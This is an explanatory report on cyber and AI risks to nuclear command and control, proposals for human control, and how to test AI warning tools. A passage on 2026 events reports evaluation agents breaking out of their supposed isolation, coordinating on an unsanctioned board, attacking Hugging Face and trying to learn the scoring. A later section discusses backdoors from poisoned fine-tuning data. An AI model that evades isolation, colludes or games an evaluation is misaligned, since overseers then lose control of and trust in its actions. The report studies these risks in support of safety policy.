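Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that an enemy's false but believable claim to have planted malicious code in nuclear weapons could shake a government's confidence as much as actually planting it.

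### The day 50 missiles went silent

At about 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based missile force at the time. An officer woke a colonel to report it, beginning with "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead", according to transcripts quoted in VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*.

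Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) recounts that early reports blamed a power failure, but the Air Force denied this. In Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010), an Air Force spokesman said that one control centre had tried to communicate in the wrong time slot and that nothing suggested malice. Air Force records later showed that the fault came from a circuit card, installed by a maintenance worker about ten hours earlier, that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch.

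Contact returned after about 45 minutes, but guards took several hours to inspect all 50 sites. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) said similar faults had occurred in 1998 at the other two missile bases.

The outage hardly weakened deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* argued that it would have mattered only if Russia had been about to attack, had known about the fault, and would have been deterred by 1,550 American warheads but not by 1,500. Officials said that an airborne control centre could still have launched the missiles. But VICE News reports that without contact, ground crews could not have stopped an unauthorised launch. The fault therefore weakened the "never" side of the always/never dilemma more than the "always" side.

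President Obama ordered an inquiry into whether a hacker could launch American missiles. Its 88-page report, *Red Domino*, has been classified since its completion in December 2011, and accounts of its findings conflict. Blair wrote, citing officials involved, that the investigators had found internet connections at the silos that could have let hackers disable the missiles' guidance. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Both could be right if Morris meant that the team had found no way for a hacker to cause a launch, since Blair was describing a way to block one.

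### Old equipment and what is replacing it

Officials have often argued that age protects the system. General Robert Kehler, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2013 that much of the system was hard to attack from outside because it was old and directly wired. When a senator asked whether Russia and China could prevent a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles, Kehler said he did not know. The NNSA told government auditors that current warheads are so old that they contain little computer equipment at risk, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Warheads due after 2030 may contain more.

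In 2017, VICE News described the American missile system as "completely air-gapped", meaning it had no direct connection to the internet or to computers that are online. An air gap helps a great deal but does not keep out every attack, because technicians still have to bring in updates and spare parts. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet.

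Keeping old equipment forever is not a realistic alternative. One system for sending messages to the nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks and cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because parts were so hard to find. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. The Space Force, Air Force and Navy are now replacing much larger parts of the network, as figures from the Congressional Research Service show:

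| Task | Present system | Replacement | Requested for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches from space | SBIRS satellites | Next-Gen OPIR, then many satellites in lower orbits | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion from a separate law |
| Carrying protected messages | AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | $1.3 billion |
| Giving leaders an airborne command post | E-4B aircraft | E-4C aircraft | $1.8 billion |
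| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B aircraft | E-130J aircraft | $1.2 billion |

According to Hays, much of the new risk arises where old equipment connects to modern digital parts. The old equipment may accept any input without checking it, because its designers never expected input from a network. Responsibility is also divided among many organisations, so one may secure its own equipment without checking the connection to the next organisation's.

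Weaknesses are cheapest to fix before a system is built. Borja cites a review which found that most errors in safety-critical software arise during design but are discovered only in later testing, when they cost more to fix. Fixing a deployed missile also means taking it out of service. Planners may have to assign its target to another missile, and they typically schedule such changes 45 days ahead. Security updates therefore reduce readiness while they are being installed, which gives commanders a reason to postpone them.

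Modern commercial software can also go out of date long before the weapon does. Around 2008 the Royal Navy put a customised version of Windows XP on its missile submarines. Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for Windows XP in 2014, though the submarines reportedly have special safeguards.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2013 that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. It saw no technical solution that would protect them completely. Borja notes that the military had not yet carried out a full cyber inspection of the nuclear arsenal beyond the land-based missiles. In 2017 the board was still calling for the "immediate establishment" of a programme to certify nuclear forces and their command network against cyberattack.

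In 2018 the GAO reported that testers had taken control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and mostly gone unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Its staff confirmed that the study included nuclear systems but did not say which ones or what the testers found in them. The report is therefore a warning about how the Pentagon buys weapons, but only weak evidence that any particular part of nuclear command is vulnerable.

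The Pentagon's nuclear review that year called the command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this could be true only at one point in time, because attackers keep improving. Congress now requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand a cyberattack. It also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of ways that weapons might be used by mistake or without authority. In January, the DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit of how well the Pentagon is reducing cyber risks in its "high-risk" nuclear command systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

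### Satellites with more than one job

The AEHF satellites carry messages for both conventional and nuclear forces. In a conventional war, an enemy has good reason to disrupt American communications early. If it attacks a shared satellite to slow down tanks and ships, Washington may think the enemy is trying to cut the president off from the nuclear forces.

Governments use the same satellites for nuclear and other communications mainly to save money, though Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say some may also do it to deter attacks on the satellites. States could promise to leave each other's nuclear communications alone, but nobody could verify the promise while the systems are mixed. Separating them would make the promise clearer, but governments would have to buy and protect two networks.

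The Pentagon also wants to use commercial systems. Thousands of small satellites are much harder to destroy than a handful of large ones, and SpaceX alone had more than 8,000 in orbit by 2025. But in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, Shabbir (2026) warns that if a civilian network carries nuclear orders, an enemy may treat all of it as a military target. The military would also depend on a company's engineers, suppliers and software updates.

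### What AI added in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

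In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks. RSA encrypts and signs messages, and its security relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or update is genuine. The other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

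Neither event shows that nuclear command systems are exposed. Hugging Face is a commercial platform on the public internet, and 1024-bit keys were already obsolete. The United States keeps secret how it encrypts nuclear orders, but since 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA) has required much longer keys wherever American national security systems use RSA. The cards in a crew's safe do not rely on factoring being difficult, because the sender and the crew already hold matching codes.

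Both events still matter to people who protect old, isolated systems. The agents were less isolated than their operators believed, and a military engineer could make the same mistake about a network. Equipment in nuclear forces can stay in service for decades, so the RSA work is a reason to search for forgotten components that still use old keys. An enemy that recorded encrypted messages years ago might also be able to read them once the encryption is broken.

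Tests of Anthropic's Mythos model are closer to military systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to more than 40 organisations to strengthen their defences. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old.

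American intelligence agencies then tried Mythos on classified systems. Senator Mark Warner said in June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. An official quoted by SecurityWeek said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Even this milder account suggests that a classified network is not necessarily secure. But "classified systems" covers many kinds of computers, and neither statement reveals whether any of those tested carry nuclear orders.

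### The AI supplier as a way in

A government that puts an AI model into its warning or planning software also has to trust the company that made the model. The company chooses the training data and writes the updates. An employee, an intruder, or a foreign government with influence over either of them could tamper with the data or updates to change how the model behaves.

Hidden changes may be hard to find. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that poisoned data could leave a hidden backdoor in small models even when it had little effect on its own. Shaw and colleagues warn that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes that person's information untrustworthy.

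A US federal appeals court accepted a version of this concern on 25 September 2026, when it upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

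The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

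The ruling is not evidence that Anthropic tampered with anything. A limit that a company states openly during negotiations is very different from a secret backdoor, because the military can plan around it or choose another supplier. But the general point applies to every AI company, including those that never argue with the Pentagon. The military could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy of a model on its own isolated computers and testing each update before installing it. The company could not then change the copy remotely, though any flaw from the original training would remain.

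### Can defenders get ahead?

AI that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Defenders have some advantages, since they own the source code, can test their systems openly and can keep a powerful model away from attackers for a while, but they still have to fix the flaws they find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI and Global Security* warns that much critical infrastructure relies on antiquated software, which may no longer have anyone who can repair it. If an attacker needs a day to exploit a new flaw and a missile force schedules its maintenance 45 days ahead, finding the flaw first helps little unless isolation keeps the attacker out until the repair.

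Machine-checked proofs offer a more lasting defence because they can rule out a whole class of errors, while testing can only show that software survived the attacks someone tried. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them.

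A proof that software is correct covers only the properties someone thought to specify. Borja describes how NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its software mistook turbulence for touchdown and switched off the engines. The software met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crash. Software proofs also cannot prevent hardware faults, such as the loose circuit card in Wyoming.

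A program that checks a launch message of about 150 characters can be small and change rarely, so engineers could realistically prove a great deal about how it behaves. But nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model will interpret every combination of sensor data correctly. Designers who want such proofs therefore have a strong reason to keep the programs that authenticate and carry orders small and separate from any AI.

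### Why doubt can make a launch more likely

A government may react to doubts about its own network before anyone attacks it. Blair (2014) argues that during the Cold War the United States pre-delegated launch authority and the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" because they feared losing contact with their forces, and that both adopted launch on warning.

A president who receives a warning can launch now or wait. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, and s the chance that an order will still get through after waiting. R is how much the president values being able to retaliate, and M is the harm of launching by mistake. Launching at once looks better when:

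p × (1 − s) × R > (1 − p) × M

If the president's confidence in the links falls from 99% to 50%, the left side becomes 50 times larger, even though the evidence of an attack has not changed.

Doubt about the sensors, by contrast, makes waiting look better, because p is lower if hackers may have faked the warning. A cyberattack could cause both doubts at once, and a president who distrusts the whole network might conclude either that the warning is false or that this is the last chance to respond.

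North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not make clear whether a cyberattack would count. The United States has reportedly tried to sabotage North Korea's missile programme by digital means, so leaders in Pyongyang have reason to suspect American sabotage when an ordinary fault occurs. An operation meant to disable North Korea's missiles could persuade its government to give launch authority to more officers or to a machine.

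Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend giving leaders more time to decide and agreeing on limits to cyberattacks against nuclear systems. In *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, Blair used the Wyoming outage to argue for taking missiles off high alert. Separate backup links would also help, because leaders have less reason to order a launch immediately if they expect to be able to do so later.

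## Promises of human control and how to check them

A government can put AI into its warning and planning systems and still promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear states have made some version of this promise. Its value depends on which steps it covers and whether anyone could tell if a government broke it.

### What governments have promised

The wording in the table comes from a guide by the Arms Control Association. The Russian text is an unofficial machine translation.

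| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use (2026) | The information behind the decision, and carrying it out |
| France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use (2022, with the United States and Britain) | The same |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times (2022), as well as the wording shared with France | The same, with an emphasis on politicians |
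| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | No particular step |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | The decision |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The decision, as a principle for all nuclear states |

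Israel and North Korea have made no comparable public promise.

China and India promise human control of the decision itself. A government could keep that promise even if software supplied every fact the leader relied on. The wording that France, Britain and the United States share goes further because it includes "informing" the decision. Taken seriously, it would apply to warning software and intelligence summaries.

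American law is narrower. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that carrying out a president's nuclear order must still require "positive human actions" when AI is in use. An officer turning a key would meet this requirement even if an AI system had misled the president. Because the provision is a statement of policy, a court would have little to enforce. The other promises are political statements that a government could withdraw or reinterpret at any time.

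Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the Chinese wording in November 2024. It is the only promise in the table that two rival nuclear states made jointly, but they did not put it in a treaty or agree on a way to check it.

Pakistan's promise depends on the phrase "meaningful human control." Russia has objected to using such terms in international agreements because international law does not define them.

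### How the nuclear states voted

Most other governments want firmer promises. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to explain, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they put these policies into practice.

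The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, summarises their reasons. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan said the text missed some risks and ignored differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose.

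These votes are poor evidence that any government plans to automate a launch. The resolution calls for human control over the whole command system, including warning computers that have processed data automatically for decades. A government could therefore sincerely promise human control of the launch decision and still reject the resolution. But because the resolution is not legally binding and asks only for voluntary reports, states that opposed it are unlikely to accept inspections soon.

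The American delegation also warned against "creating a global governance regime", its stated reason for rejecting a companion resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference. Much of the language about human control came from talks on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014. In November 2026, they still had not decided whether future rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

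### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke.

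Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

If Bessent described it accurately, the new understanding is much broader than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear use. It is also harder to rely on because it has no text. Neither side can show whether it applies to software that picks targets after a person has approved a mission, and a later government could deny that it exists. If both sides use it, the incident channel may matter more in practice, because it gives officials someone to call when a system goes wrong.

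On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The nuclear promises lack disclosure and independent checks. But the compact is a proposal about AI in general, and Britain voted against resolution 80/23. Three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are not G20 members.

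Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Even so, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. One reason to think so is that a government gives up very little by promising human control, though this also means that the promise alone is weak evidence that humans are in control.

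### What "human in the loop" leaves open

In 2012, the American military defined a weapon with a human in the loop as one that requires a person to select and authorise the specific targets. A nuclear weapon meets that definition if a president picks the strike plan from the Black Book, no matter how bad the information behind the choice is.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that states have not defined which actions a person must control. That person could be the president, a planner who chose the targets years earlier, or an officer who turns a key when a light comes on. States also define nuclear command systems differently, so two governments could sign the same commitment and apply it to different equipment. In China the term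 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition also covers planning, decision-making and management of the forces.

The commander of STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This does not mean that AI recommends launches. But software that selects what a commander sees already affects the decision, and a rule about who gives the final order does not cover that influence.

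Most military buyers want AI for its speed. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a UN forum warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a panellist defended delay because the slowness of diplomats and other human channels can calm a confrontation.

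Human control requires that the people reviewing the software's recommendations could realistically reject them. Someone who has never seen the software make a mistake, or whose career would suffer after a wrong refusal, may approve whatever it recommends. Commanders can measure this by planting false recommendations in exercises, without warning, and counting how many the staff reject. If the staff catch 29 planted errors in a row, commanders can be about 95% confident that the staff would miss fewer than one in ten under the same conditions (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Showing that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 in a row. A bad result would show that the human check does not work, but a good one would be only partly reassuring, because a real crisis would be more frightening than any exercise.

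### Four proposals compared

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are regular, independent and comprehensive searches for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. The group warns that AI may undermine both assumptions.

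Such reviews can lead to changes. One that Jeane Kirkpatrick led for the Pentagon in the early 1990s recommended the coded locks that American missile submarines now have. But a periodic review can miss changes to software that is updated every month.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests for individual AI tools. Testers would measure how often a tool invents false information, using data like those it would handle in service, which may be highly classified. They would watch tired, distracted or pressured operators use the tool, and they would attack it to see how the software and its users react. Pentagon policy officials, STRATCOM, the military research agency DARPA and the NNSA would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it.

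This is the most concrete of the four proposals, but the memo sets no score that a tool must reach, and STRATCOM would help judge tools that it wants to use. An independent fail-safe review could check those judgements, so the two proposals work better together.

SIPRI's governance options are mainly for diplomats. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then agree on principles for accountability and testing. They also see launch on warning as a promising topic for talks, because all states that keep this option have reason to fear a false alarm that AI makes worse. Existing forums could host the talks.

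*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial in the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, urges governments to go further and make a formal, preferably binding, commitment to human control. It also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. A slower launch plan would protect against both human and machine error, but it is the proposal that militaries are most likely to resist.

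| Proposal | What it requires | Who would do it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | A regular search for weaknesses across the whole nuclear system | Independent reviewers with access to secrets, in each nuclear state | Whether a review took place, and any findings a government publishes |
| Risk framework (Federation of American Scientists) | Tests of each tool, its users and its resistance to attack | Pentagon offices, STRATCOM and the NNSA | The test methods, if published, but probably not the results |
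| Governance options (Su and colleagues) | Shared definitions, principles and safety standards | Diplomats and technical experts from nuclear states | The agreed text |
| Commitment, firebreaks and slower launch plans (Arms Control Today) | A political or legal agreement, and changes to software and war plans | The major nuclear states | Visible changes to the forces, but not the software |

Participants in the February 2026 meeting that the Federation of American Scientists described also suggested that AI companies could publicly refuse to supply systems that hold launch authority, and set up regular channels for reporting incidents to the government. A company's refusal would help only where the government buys from that company. Participants also thought that developers often do not understand nuclear operations, and that the officials who write the rules often do not understand current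 AI.

### What anyone could verify

Inspectors cannot verify human control the way they could count the warheads on a missile under New START. The host could change a warning program after an inspection without the inspector knowing, and no nuclear state would show a rival the software that protects it from surprise attack.

Cryptography helps a little. A government could publish a program's digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from its code, and later show inspectors a copy that matches. This would prove that nobody had altered the copy since publication, but not that the command centre was using it.

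Foreign governments can still learn something from budgets, procurement records and changes to the forces. For example, journalists used Russian procurement records to trace the upgrade of a Dead Hand command post. Inspectors could also confirm that a state stores its warheads away from its missiles. This separation makes a mistaken launch take longer, whatever the software does.

The best checks on promises of human control are domestic. In the United States, members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the Pentagon's inspector general can examine secret programmes and report publicly that a problem exists without describing it. Their access is incomplete, and the Air Force has concealed an accident from a review team before. Outsiders know of no comparable independent body for Russian, Chinese or North Korean nuclear forces.

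### Assessing one tool

Suppose a contractor offers a tool that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and shows leaders a single probability that an attack is under way. The six questions below draw on the failures and proposals already described. Any one answer in the last column, or an answer of "We do not know", should bar the tool from use in a nuclear decision, because strengths elsewhere cannot make up for it.

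| Question | How to test it | Answer that should bar the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Are its sources independent? | Trace each input to its origin, and feed it one real signal with pure noise from the other sensors | It counts one piece of evidence twice, or hides the separate readings |
| What does it do with unfamiliar input? | Replay old false alarms that it has never seen, along with new ones invented by outsiders | It gives a high score without any warning that the case is strange |
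| How much time does it leave the user? | Time full exercises with and without it | Leaders have less time to weigh the evidence than before |
| Can people work when it is off? | Switch it off without notice | Officers cannot assess an alarm in time |
| Who can change it? | Try to alter the model or its settings without permission | One person, or the supplier, can change it alone |
| How do people report its errors? | Plant an error and see who hears about it | Reports stay inside the office that runs the tool |

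The contractor points out that the screen shows the satellite and radar readings separately, beside the combined score. But testers find that some of the intelligence reports come from analysts who had just seen the same satellite alert, so those reports can't be counted as independent evidence.

Counting the same evidence twice can raise the estimated chance of an attack from 9% to 99%. Suppose the chance beforehand is 1 in 10,000, and a satellite alert is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 gives about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of attack. If the tool treats an analyst's report of that alert as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, it multiplies by 1,000 again. The odds become 100 to 1, and the screen shows 99%, although the sensors have detected nothing new. A tool that makes this error should be barred until engineers label every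 report with its origin and stop the software from counting repeats.

Next, testers remove research rockets from the training data and replay the Norwegian launch of 1995. The tool gives a 70% chance of attack and does not mark the case as unfamiliar, so it fails again. The contractor could add research rockets to the training data, but the next surprise will probably be something else, so the testers need new cases that the contractor never sees.

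In timed exercises, the tool saves officers two minutes, but they spend three minutes explaining the score to the person playing the president. The net loss of one minute would cut the time to deliberate in Bruce Blair's timetable from seven minutes to six, so the tool fails a third check. Showing the score only to warning officers might avoid this delay.

The tool does better on the next two questions. Officers who lose the tool without notice still assess the alarm within three minutes. Two people must approve every update, and engineers repeat all the tests before installing it. Finally, the testers plant an error. The office that bought the tool records the error but tells nobody else. This fourth failure is the easiest to correct, because the office only has to send its reports to an independent reviewer as well.

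The tool should not go on a leader's screen, but barring it completely would deprive officers of something that might help them dismiss a false alarm. A sensible next step would be to run it for two years and record its scores without showing them to anyone on duty. At NORAD's average rate from 1977 to 1984, it would score about 288 doubtful signals in that time. If none received a high score, the tool's false-alarm rate on such signals would probably be below about 1%. The trial would not test whether the tool would miss a real attack, and it would provide little evidence of how the tool would perform in a crisis.

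If it passed, warning officers could use it as a reason to recheck the evidence, but it should never count as one of the two independent kinds of sensor that the American procedure requires. Someone would also have to monitor how its use changes over time. Participants in the February meeting warned of "function creep", in which a military approves a tool for a low-risk task and then starts using it for more sensitive decisions.

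### Are limits worth adopting alone?

Governments have two serious objections to limits on AI in nuclear command. A rival could cheat undetected, and a state that held back could lose an advantage. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may push states to automate more.

Both objections are strong against some limits. If one state stopped using AI to search for enemy submarines, it would give up a military advantage, and its rival would get most of the benefit. It would reasonably want the rival to stop too, and want a way to check that it had. The same is true of a promise not to attack command networks.

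They are much weaker for the six questions above. A tool that puts the chance of attack at 99% after one satellite alert endangers its owner whether or not the rival uses a similar tool. The owner therefore gains from finding the fault, even if the rival breaks every promise it has made. The tests also allow useful AI, since a tool that passes them could go into service.

Testing takes time, and a state that delays a good tool may have worse warning of an attack in the meantime. This drawback is small for the United States, which can rely on its submarines, but larger for a state that keeps most of its weapons on land or has an enemy whose missiles could arrive in a few minutes. Such a state may accept a less thoroughly tested tool, although its leaders would also have the least time to notice a mistake.

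Governments have reason to keep test results secret, because a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. They could still publish the questions the tests were meant to answer. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new coded locks on American weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States had installed the locks for its own safety and did not need Soviet agreement, but it also had an interest in safer Soviet weapons because a mistaken Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.
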